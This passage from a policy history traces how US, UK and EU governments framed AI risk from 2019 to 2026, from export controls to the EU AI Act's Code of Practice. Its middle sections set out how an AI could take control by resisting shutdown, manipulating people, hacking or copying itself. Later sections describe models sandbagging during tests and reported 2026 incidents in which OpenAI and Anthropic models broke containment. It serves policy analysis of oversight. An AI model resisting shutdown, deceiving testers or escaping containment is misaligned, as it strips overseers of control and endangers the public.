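| Propaganda that AI writes and aims at individuals | A 24-hour operations centre to counter foreign disinformation, and research on detecting fakes |
| Foreign states collecting Americans' personal data | Data security as a test when officials screen foreign investments |
| Faster and stealthier cyberattacks | Defences that use AI, and a joint planning centre |
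| Attacks that deceive or corrupt AI systems | Government teams that try to break the systems first |
| Engineered diseases and a Chinese lead in biotechnology | A broader national biodefence strategy |

The commission's most expensive proposals were meant to keep the United States ahead. It wanted the government to double non-defence AI research spending every year, to $32 billion in 2026. It also proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president and worked-out export controls with allies on the machines that make advanced chips. It said the United States should aim to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Most of the money would have gone to researchers, chipmakers and the armed forces. In these proposals, the danger plainly comes from human intent.

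The commissioners dealt more directly with autonomous systems when they discussed weapons. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* warned of "unintended conflict escalation". *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons*, an article on the law and security website Just Security, traced this risk to system failures, unknown interactions between opposing systems, and the speed of fighting. For example, a patrol drone might misread a manoeuvre and fire, and the other side's defences might fire back before any officer understood what had happened.

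The commission wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to ask Russia and China to do the same. It also wanted talks with both countries about how AI could turn a crisis into a war. But it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It judged the Pentagon's reviews good enough and saw little evidence that competitors had equally rigorous ones, so even here it worried more about other countries' weapons than American ones.

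NSCAI also devoted a chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, to unreliable systems. The commissioners argued that if AI systems behave unpredictably, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them", and they asked for better testing and for standards from NIST. The chapter treats unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI, much as Trump's 2019 order had treated public distrust. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* presents more general AI as a direction for research and doesn't discuss whether people could control it.

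The US government did much of what the commission wanted. In 2022 Congress provided about $52 billion for the American chip industry, and the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In its nuclear review that year, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on using nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control such decisions. The commission's influence is harder to establish. Congress had already authorised a chip subsidy programme in January 2021, two months before the report came out, and Congress never came close to spending $32 billion a year on civilian AI research.

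### One sentence about AGI in the British strategy

In September 2021 the UK government's *National AI Strategy* set out a ten-year plan to make Britain an "AI superpower". In one sentence near the end, ministers wrote that they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. This was a departure from the White House, which had told policymakers in 2016 to give such worries little weight, and from Villani's team, which had called them speculative.

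The next paragraph turned to risks "here and now", including deepfakes, disinformation from authoritarian regimes, and attacks on critical infrastructure. Ministers then promised protection both from "bad actors using AI" and from "unsafe future versions of the technology itself". They had separated human intent from autonomous systems more clearly than most governments, but their instruments against the second danger were weak:

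- The Office for AI would organise ways to assess long-term risks, which included checking how much technical expertise the government had.
- Officials would work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers to understand how to prevent catastrophic risks.
- The government would monitor progress in AI more precisely, as the White House had recommended five years earlier.

None of these had its own budget or a deadline. The strongest legal power in the passage was the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers screen investments and block hostile ones. Ministers meant it for "a small number of potentially concerning actors", so it addresses danger from human intent. It could stop a hostile state from buying a British laboratory, but it would not apply to a dangerous model trained by a friendly company.

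The strategy was more ambitious about ordinary regulation. The government had agreed with the Lords in 2018 that existing regulators should handle AI, each in its own sector. It now admitted that their rules could contradict each other and that some problems might fall outside every regulator's remit. It promised to respond in a white paper in early 2022.

### From the white paper to the taskforce

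The white paper came out a year late, on 29 March 2023. Ministers kept the existing regulators in charge and gave them five principles, on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. They did not propose to put the principles into law straight away. They saw the danger mostly as institutional failure. The white paper gave existential risk from AGI as an example of an unlikely but high-impact danger that a central unit should monitor.

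OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, and the white paper soon looked out of date. In April the government gave £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the large general models that underlie many AI products. At first the taskforce was meant partly to give Britain its own capability in these models and to encourage their wide adoption. In May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and all three signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By June Sunak had announced an international summit on AI safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned publicly about a race to build AGI, to lead the taskforce. In September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce and concentrated on safety research.

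Sunak explained the change in a speech on 26 October. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, he wanted to address people's fears about AI "head on". The government published three papers with the speech. One drew on intelligence assessments to describe the risks of generative AI up to 2025. GO-Science, the government's science office, consulted more than 50 experts for another, on longer-term scenarios. The third, *Frontier AI*, was the main discussion paper and contained the fullest argument about loss of control that any government had published by then. Officials stated that it did not represent government policy, so it is better evidence of what ministers wanted their guests to discuss than of what they had decided to do.

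### How people might lose control

The paper is about "frontier AI", which officials defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They described two ways people might lose control of such systems.

People might willingly give up control to AI. Companies already used algorithms that caused harm, such as medical software that misdiagnosed patients, because they were cheaper than human judgement or worked at least as well overall. As AI improves, competition gives companies more reason to use it for important decisions, and many people trust it more than they should. Once an economy depends on AI, taking decisions back from it becomes expensive and perhaps risky, because nobody fully understands what the systems have changed. Society could then change in ways that few people want and no developer intended. Officials compared this to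 climate change, which has also been hard to stop even after people recognised it.

AI systems might also take control. This requires both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed. The paper's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers cannot write a complex goal directly in code. They train a system to score well on some measure of what people prefer, and it may learn a goal that differs from the intended one.
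2. Many possible goals are easier to achieve with less human control. For instance, a system that has learned to keep a service running at all costs does better if nobody can switch it off.
3. Future systems may consistently take actions that advance their goals. Such a system might therefore reduce human control without anyone telling it to.
4. It would still need to overcome people's countermeasures, perhaps by manipulating them, hacking computers or copying itself to new machines.
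5. To cause a catastrophe, it would also need some control over something important, such as military or financial systems.

The argument needs fewer steps if a criminal gives a system a harmful objective, such as preserving itself. The officials also mentioned people who regard advanced AI as humanity's natural successor and might welcome the result.

The first step had the best evidence in 2023, because researchers had seen many systems learn unintended goals in the laboratory. The argument depends most on the third step. A system that could achieve its goal more easily with less human control would not necessarily try to reduce that control, because it might have learned to respect certain limits or to pursue its goals only within a single task. Officials acknowledged that some researchers doubted whether anyone could assess such scenarios, while others thought loss of control was the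 default outcome.

For the fourth step, they had only early signs. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model whose suggestions supported one view, and they later tended to agree with that view. Other researchers had found that models could keep up a lie in simple games, and that larger models lied more persuasively. But AI agents of the time often got stuck in loops, and none could copy itself and survive on the internet. Agents have since become much better at hacking, as the OpenAI escape of July 2026 showed. The escape is weaker evidence for the third step, because OpenAI had given its models a hacking task.

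### Misuse and social harm in the same paper

Loss of control was one of three headings in the discussion paper. Under another, misuse, officials covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. They were cautious about the weapons because studies had not yet checked whether a chatbot helped people more than a web search did. They were more confident about hacking, because AI already saved skilled attackers time, for example by helping to write viruses that change to avoid detection. Models still often gave unhelpful answers, however.

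Under societal harms, the paper discussed unreliable information, job disruption and bias. It explained that removing race or sex from the training data rarely cures bias, since a model can infer both from names, addresses and other details. It also warned that developers in a race might spend too little on safety, because society bears most of the harm from an accident.

The three headings do not match the three sources of danger, and loss of control draws on all of them:

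| Part of the paper | What starts the harm | Source of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Societal harms | A company or public body uses a biased or unreliable model | Mostly institutional failure |
| Misuse | A criminal or hostile state uses a model | Human intent |
| Loss of control: people give it away | Competition pushes organisations to rely on AI | Institutional failure, on a large scale |
| Loss of control: a bad actor orders it | Someone gives a system a harmful goal | Human intent |
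| Loss of control: a system takes it | A system pursues a goal nobody gave it | Autonomous systems |

An economy that slowly becomes dependent on AI and a model that escapes from a laboratory need different policies. A test for self-copying would not detect the dependence. Rules that require human decisions in hospitals or banks might prevent it, but they would not stop a model from escaping.

Officials also applied the word "misaligned" loosely, to recommendation algorithms that increase people's consumption of extremist content. If a company designed such an algorithm to maximise viewing time, the algorithm is working as intended, and the failure is the company's choice of goal. Calling it misaligned makes today's harms look like early cases of a machine escaping control and makes the company look less responsible.

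### What the countries signed at Bletchley

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, picked out the declaration's central sentence, which warned of substantial risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" and connected the issues of control with how well AI follows what people intend.

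That sentence listed human intent and autonomous systems together without ranking them. The signatories also recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns, and elsewhere in the declaration listed fairness, bias and privacy. They said companies developing frontier models had a strong responsibility for safety, but bound nobody to any specific action.

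The wording was broad enough for governments with very different worries to sign it. China's rules for generative AI, which had taken effect that August, were mainly about what the public reads. The American export controls treated China as a danger. Both governments could agree that a machine outside human control would be bad, partly because doing so accused neither of them.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) include one session entirely about loss of control. Participants in another session warned that nobody can withdraw an openly released model if it turns out to be dangerous. This is a problem whether the danger comes from the model's users or from its own behaviour.

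### The AI Safety Institute and its budget

Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed in 2025. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its job was to test advanced models, do basic safety research, and share what it learned with governments, companies and the public. It was not a regulator and could not order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. At Bletchley several leading developers made a voluntary promise to let governments test models before release.

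The institute's founding plan set four priorities for testing: whether a model could help people do harm, how it affected society, how well its safeguards withstood attack, and whether it could escape human control. To assess the risk of escape, testers would examine abilities such as deceiving operators and self-copying. The institute therefore covered all three sources of danger, although its tests for weapons and hacking addressed people who might misuse a model.

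The institute inherited the taskforce's initial £100 million. The government also promised to fund it at the 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade, provided that the institute could show it still needed the money. This was a much stronger commitment than the one in the 2021 strategy, in which the government had promised to assess its own expertise. Two years later, the government was hiring researchers who could test the models.

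Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks. The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May with contributions from 75 experts. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated an advisory panel. The British institute hosted the secretariat, but the experts had full discretion over the contents.

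They classified loss of control as a malfunction, along with faulty products and bias, and separate from malicious use. Their chapter on risks has about six pages on malicious use, seven on malfunctions and nine on wider effects such as lost jobs. In the 2026 edition, malicious use takes up about half the pages. Some of the change reflects longer reports and better evidence of crime, so it does not prove that the experts had become less worried about machines.

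### Biden's definition of a dangerous model

Two days before the summit, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The order created a legal category, the *dual-use foundation model*. This was a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that could be used in many contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of dangerous abilities:

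1. making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
2. enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many possible targets;
3. permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The order combined two sources of danger in one definition, as the Bletchley Declaration did. The danger clearly comes from human intent when a non-expert wants a biological weapon, and from the autonomous system when a model deceives its overseers. Automated hacking fits either source, since a criminal could order an attack or an agent could start one to finish some other task. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these abilities.

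Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so Biden also set a provisional threshold based on computing power. Companies had to report any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Companies also had to report large computing clusters, which the order defined partly by a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach the threshold for a general model in

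10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity and would take longer. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had needed about a fifth of the threshold, so the rule was written for the next generation of models. But it would have become less useful over time. The British discussion paper reported that better algorithms roughly halved the computing power needed for a given performance each year. At that rate, performance that required 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would require about 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later, well below the threshold.

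A company training a model above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Until NIST issued guidance, the reports had to include the results of any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. He did not require companies to get permission to release a model, so they could legally release one even after reporting an alarming test result.

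Officials described the third ability differently when they began to apply the order. In July 2024 NIST published draft guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models. Its summary kept the examples of weapons and cyberattacks, but replaced the model that evades human control with one "helping bad actors" to hide malicious activity. The danger now came from human intent rather than from autonomous systems. The guidelines dealt only with misuse, so the change does not show that NIST had dismissed loss of control. But it was easier to write guidance about criminals, whose aims officials understand, than about a model that might deceive its testers.

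Congress showed the same preference. Wasil and Durgin collected public statements about extreme risks, including Bengio's warning to senators in 2023 that loss of control could become possible within a few years. But in 2024 four senators proposed a framework for extreme risks that concentrated on adversaries and terrorists who might use AI to build biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how many American politicians took either danger seriously.

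Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Until then, it was the closest the United States had come to a binding national rule about loss of control, though it only required companies to report what they knew.

### The Gladstone report

The State Department had ordered a more alarming study in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. It paid $250,000 to Gladstone AI, a small company that taught government staff about AI. Édouard Harris, Jérémie Harris and Mark Beall delivered *Defense in Depth* in February 2024, and it became public in March. They spoke to more than 200 people over about a year, including officials, security experts and employees of leading AI companies.

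The Gladstone team named two dangers. *Weaponization* was the use of AI for catastrophic attacks, such as releasing an engineered disease or crippling a power grid. *Loss of control* meant that an advanced system would pursue its own goals and resist attempts to stop it. The team wrote that, in the worst case, either could threaten humanity with extinction. They thought competition made both dangers worse, because a laboratory that paused to improve its security or alignment could lose its lead.

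Their proposals went much further than Biden's order:

- Congress would create an agency to license the training and release of powerful models.
- The agency would set a ceiling on computing power, and training a model above it would be illegal. As one possible level, the team suggested slightly more than the most advanced models of the time had used.
- Congress would consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy, with prison as a possible punishment.
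- The government would fund alignment research and tighten controls on advanced chips.

A ban on publishing weights mainly guards against misuse by people, because it keeps a model away from those who would do harm with it. The ceiling on training also guards against autonomous systems, because it stops developers from building models that could escape or deceive people.

Greg Allen of CSIS told *Time* magazine that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ceiling. He expected it to prefer transparency requirements unless some outside shock changed the politics. The anonymous interviews were also poor evidence for the probability of a catastrophe, though such interviews are a good way to learn about weak security inside companies, because employees may fear punishment for speaking openly. The team asked some laboratory employees for the chance that AI would cause global and irreversible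 harm in 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The researchers presented this as an informal exercise, and no such catastrophe occurred that year.

*Defense in Depth* carried a disclaimer that it did not reflect the views of the State Department or the government. When CNN asked about the report, the White House pointed to Biden's order, which already required companies to report on their most powerful models. Congress created no licensing agency and set no ceiling. The decision to commission the report is good evidence that some officials wanted to hear about loss of control in 2022, but little evidence that the government accepted the diagnosis.

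### Did loss of control distract from present harms?

Critics objected to the new framing. Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and other organisations told Sunak in a letter that he had shut out the people AI affected most. They thought the summit gave too much attention to remote, speculative dangers when employers were already using algorithms to dismiss workers and banks were using them to refuse loans. The critics also worried about who was influencing Sunak. Companies that warn of a future superintelligence can seem responsible, and the warning draws attention away from the products they already sell and toward one they have not built.

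Kamala Harris, the American vice president, made part of this argument in London on the summit's first day. She asked whether a faulty algorithm was not an existential threat to an old man who lost his health insurance because of it. Her government did address such harms to some extent. Biden's order also told agencies to act against discrimination in housing, benefits and criminal justice, and in March 2024 the White House required federal agencies to test AI that affected people's rights or safety.

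The British discussion paper recorded the objection and offered a partial reply. Officials wrote that discrimination can itself be "a kind of alignment problem", because a biased system behaves in a way its developers did not intend. If so, research on how to make models do what people want could help both a job applicant and a laboratory worried about a model escaping. This is true of some research, such as work on explaining a model's decisions. But a rejected applicant also needs a regulator who can inspect the employer's software and a way to win compensation, which a better understanding of neural networks will not provide.

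A second reply is that concern about the future need not reduce concern about the present. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This is evidence against the claim that the public has a fixed supply of attention, but it is weak evidence about ministers, who have a fixed amount of money and time for legislation.

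The critics had a stronger case about money in Britain than in the United States. In February 2024 the British government announced £10 million to help all its existing regulators deal with AI, a tenth of the initial funding for the taskforce and its successor. Regulators also had their own budgets, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Even so, the institute had specialist staff and was promised funding for the rest of the decade. The regulators responsible for jobs, loans and medical software received five principles but no new powers to enforce them.

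## 2023 to 2026: the EU adds rules for the most capable models

When governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, EU negotiators were still arguing about whether their AI law should cover models such as GPT-4. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted software into risk tiers by the purpose its maker stated, and a model with thousands of uses did not fit any of them. The final AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a separate chapter on such models. By late 2026 officials were using that chapter to ask two American companies how their models had got out of tests.

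### How general-purpose models got into the law

An EU law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit. Some ministers had noticed the gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT. France drafted duties for general-purpose systems when it chaired the Council in the first half of 2022. OpenAI lobbied against treating such systems as high-risk, according to a document that *Time* magazine published in 2023. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, ministers agreed on a text that left the details of the duties to a later measure.

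Millions of people were soon using ChatGPT, which the draft AI Act could hardly classify. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to make developers of foundation models reduce foreseeable risks before release. More than 150 executives, from companies such as Renault and Siemens, replied in an open letter that the rules would make Europe less competitive.

The most serious opposition came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risks lay in how people apply AI, not in the technology. By this reasoning, a bank that uses a model to refuse loans needs rules, but the model's developer mostly does not. The 2021 draft used the same reasoning, which overlooks the risk that a model departs from its instructions on its own.

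The argument about applications was reasonable enough, but France also had a commercial reason to make it. Mistral AI, founded in Paris that April, was the country's best hope of competing with OpenAI. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised the company and held shares in it.

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. All developers of general-purpose models would have light duties, and only those with the most capable models would have to manage large-scale risks. Developers could still use a code of practice to show that they complied, as the three governments had wanted, but the Commission would be able to fine them. President Macron complained within days that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France gave way in February 2024, and all 27 governments approved the text.

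### When a model counts as a systemic risk

The Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can competently perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Its developer must document it, publish a summary of the training data, adopt a copyright policy, and give information to companies that build on it. The last duty partly solves a problem in the 2021 draft, which would have made a small company vouch for a hiring tool built on a model it could not inspect.

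Developers have safety duties only if the model poses *systemic risk*. The legal definition, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, reproduce, has three parts:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
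- It can spread at scale through the products and services that depend on the model.

Regulators would find this hard to apply to a model still in training, so legislators added a shortcut based on computing power. They presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order. By the estimate that put GPT-4 at a fifth of Biden's threshold, GPT-4 needed

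0.2 × 10²⁶ = 2 × 10²⁵ operations,

or twice the EU's threshold. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is less capable than the number suggests, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

The threshold is quickly becoming outdated. The experts who wrote the safety rules in the Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise it or to add tests of what models can do. Otherwise, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could spend its time on ordinary models.

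The developer of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that run it.

The definition covers the harm a systemic risk could do, but not what might cause it. Legislators addressed the causes in a recital, reproduced in full on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page. They wrote that systemic risks depend on misuse, reliability, fairness and security, on how autonomously a model acts, and on which tools it can use. They also referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU had signed five weeks before the deal. Other risks they mentioned were models that copy themselves or train other models, weapons, hacking, bias and disinformation.

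The recital therefore includes all three sources of danger without ranking them. But a recital creates no duties, and a developer could not tell from this one what to test.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

Independent experts turned the recital into tests. The Commission appointed them in 2024, and they finished the Code of Practice in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio was one of three chairs for the chapter on safety, while also leading the international scientific report. Signatories with the most advanced models must always assess four risks:

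| Risk | What the company has to consider | Source of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or more harmful | Mostly human intent |
| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically | Mostly human intent |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful people | Mostly human intent |
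| Loss of control | Whether people could become unable to direct, modify or shut down the model | Autonomous systems |

Discrimination is not one of the four systemic risks, although the recital mentions it. Samwald and colleagues told companies to consider it when they look for other systemic risks. The legal definition probably explains the omission, because it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, and cheap, simple models can discriminate too. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool has to rely on the rules for high-risk systems instead.

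The experts defined loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They listed possible causes, including deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and a model that improves AI systems by itself. In 2018 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group had described how a self-improving system could lose its alignment, but then deleted the passage. Seven years later, the idea appeared again in a document that signatory companies had to act on.

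The chapter is unusually explicit that AI models could act as adversaries. Its definition of deception covers a model that detects it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Companies must also protect their models from insider threats, which the chapter defines to include AI models as well as spies and disgruntled employees.

### A coding agent before release

The 2021 draft would have required no safety tests for an AI agent whose stated purpose was to write software. If the agent ran on a model above the threshold and the developer signed the Code, the developer would have to do roughly the following:

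1. **Write a framework.** The company explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks it sets measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. It has to finish the framework at least two weeks before release.
2. **Describe what could go wrong.** One scenario might have the agent copy its own weights to a rented server while trying to finish a task.
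3. **Test the model.** The company uses the best methods available, including open-ended tests that could reveal behaviour nobody expected. It normally brings in independent evaluators, and has to justify leaving them out.
4. **Estimate the risk.** It judges how likely and how severe the harm is. A word such as "moderate" is enough, so two companies could reach different answers from the same results.
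5. **Decide.** The company compares the results with its own levels and leaves a margin for error, for example because testers may have missed some of the model's abilities. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and starts again, or doesn't release the model.
6. **Report.** By the day of release, the AI Office normally receives the company's reasons, the test results, and at least five random samples from each relevant test.

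The main weakness of the procedure is that the company sets its own limits and does not need the AI Office's approval for the release. A company under pressure could choose lenient limits, but it has to write them down and defend them to officials, who can compare them with its competitors' limits. Until 2025, published safety frameworks were largely voluntary, and a company could change its own without explaining the change to any regulator.

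After release, the company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a death within ten. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems without authorization.

These remedies apply to companies even when the danger comes from a model, which makes sense because officials cannot fine a model. A company must assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or products, and it may not punish employees who report dangers to the authorities. Because the Code relies on companies, its protection against a misaligned model is limited by the quality of their tests.

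### Who signed

According to Euronews (2025), 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Meta refused, complaining that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company had signed. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies, including Anthropic, plus xAI for the safety chapter. Meta and the big Chinese laboratories were still missing.

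The law also binds companies that did not sign, but they have to prove compliance in some other way. Signing gives a company less paperwork and more legal certainty, but it is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the Commission can still investigate a signatory.

### The strategies of 2025 and the fear of falling behind

In the same years, the Commission's strategies described a different danger, that Europe would build and use too little AI. The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 was mostly about computing power, data, skills and getting companies to use AI. Only about 13.5% of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2024. The Commission wanted to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

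The Apply AI Strategy followed in October 2025. It directed about €1 billion towards the use of AI in industries such as health care, energy and manufacturing, and encouraged public bodies to consider European suppliers. Part of the concern, as in the Villani report, was dependence on American platforms. In both documents, the worst outcome is a Europe that uses too little AI and buys it from others. That danger, like the one in Trump's 2019 order, does not fit the three sources well.

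A government can subsidise AI and regulate it too, as governments do with medicines. But the two policies overlap closely here. If each chip in a gigafactory sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is realistic for chips of that time, the whole site would reach the systemic-risk threshold in

10²⁵ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁵ seconds, or about three days.

The EU was therefore helping to pay for machines built mainly to train the models that its own law presumes to be risky. Spending on supervision was far smaller. The chairs of the safety chapter asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to enforce the Act as a whole. They complained that nobody at the Office had the job of following the most advanced research, and pointed out that Britain's institute had hired leading experts even though it had no regulation to enforce.

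### The delay to the high-risk rules

Fear of falling behind also changed the law. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused to delay the duties for general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2025. But in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that would delay the rules for high-risk systems.

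The Commission's argument was practical. The committees writing the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were months behind schedule, and several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that would carry out inspections. In its text, the Council of the EU also expressed concern for companies that outgrow the legal definition of a small business and suddenly face the same rules as large ones.

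The European Parliament voted on the amendment at its June 2026 session, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment and exam marking, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, so legislators were willing to act faster against people who mean harm.

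The delay reversed the priorities of 2021, when the Commission had aimed the Act mainly at careless companies. By August 2026 officials could fine a company over its handling of loss of control, but job applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool would have to wait another 16 months for the Act's main protections. The 2024 timetable had already scheduled the rules for general-purpose models one year before those for listed purposes, and the amendment extended the gap to 28 months.

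Thousands of companies sell or use high-risk systems, and many of them lobbied for a delay. The duties for the most capable models affect only a handful of companies, most of them American. The timing of the rules therefore does not show that the EU had come to see the most capable models as more dangerous than employers who use AI carelessly.

### The first investigations

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explained a few days before. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

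The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists about the demands but did not name the companies.

The Commission's first hard case was the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. A panel of scientists who advise the AI Office helped write the questions. Officials wanted to know about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether anyone in the EU was affected, and what the companies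 had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

In that notice, published on 25 November, the Commission called the events "loss-of-control incidents". Anthropic had described its own as closer to an operational failure. The Commission's label is debatable under the Code's definition, because the people running the tests could presumably still have shut the models down once they noticed what was happening. But they had not noticed in time, so their ability to stop the models was of little use.

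Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

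### Does the law cover a test?

Virkkunen said in October that Europe's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue AI agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). Several lawyers doubted this because the AI Act exempts research, and two companies' models had escaped during tests.

The exemption appears in two places. The definition of a general-purpose model, quoted on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 111* page, leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. Legislators wanted to spare laboratories paperwork for experiments that might never become products. A company could therefore argue that an unreleased model it is testing is not legally a general-purpose AI model, so the company cannot have broken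 the rules for such models.

The Commission has several possible replies, of different strength:

- **The tests are part of the duty.** In the recital reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* page, legislators called for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". It would be odd to require a test and then ignore how the company ran it. But the company could reply that it only has to show good results by the time it sells the model.
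- **The test reached the real world.** Article 2 does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, however, and nobody planned these break-ins.
- **The companies signed the Code.** Signatories promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. The promise is voluntary, and a code cannot extend the law behind it.
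- **The companies already sell similar models.** Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss with one model can require a company to revise its safety report on a similar one that is already on the market.

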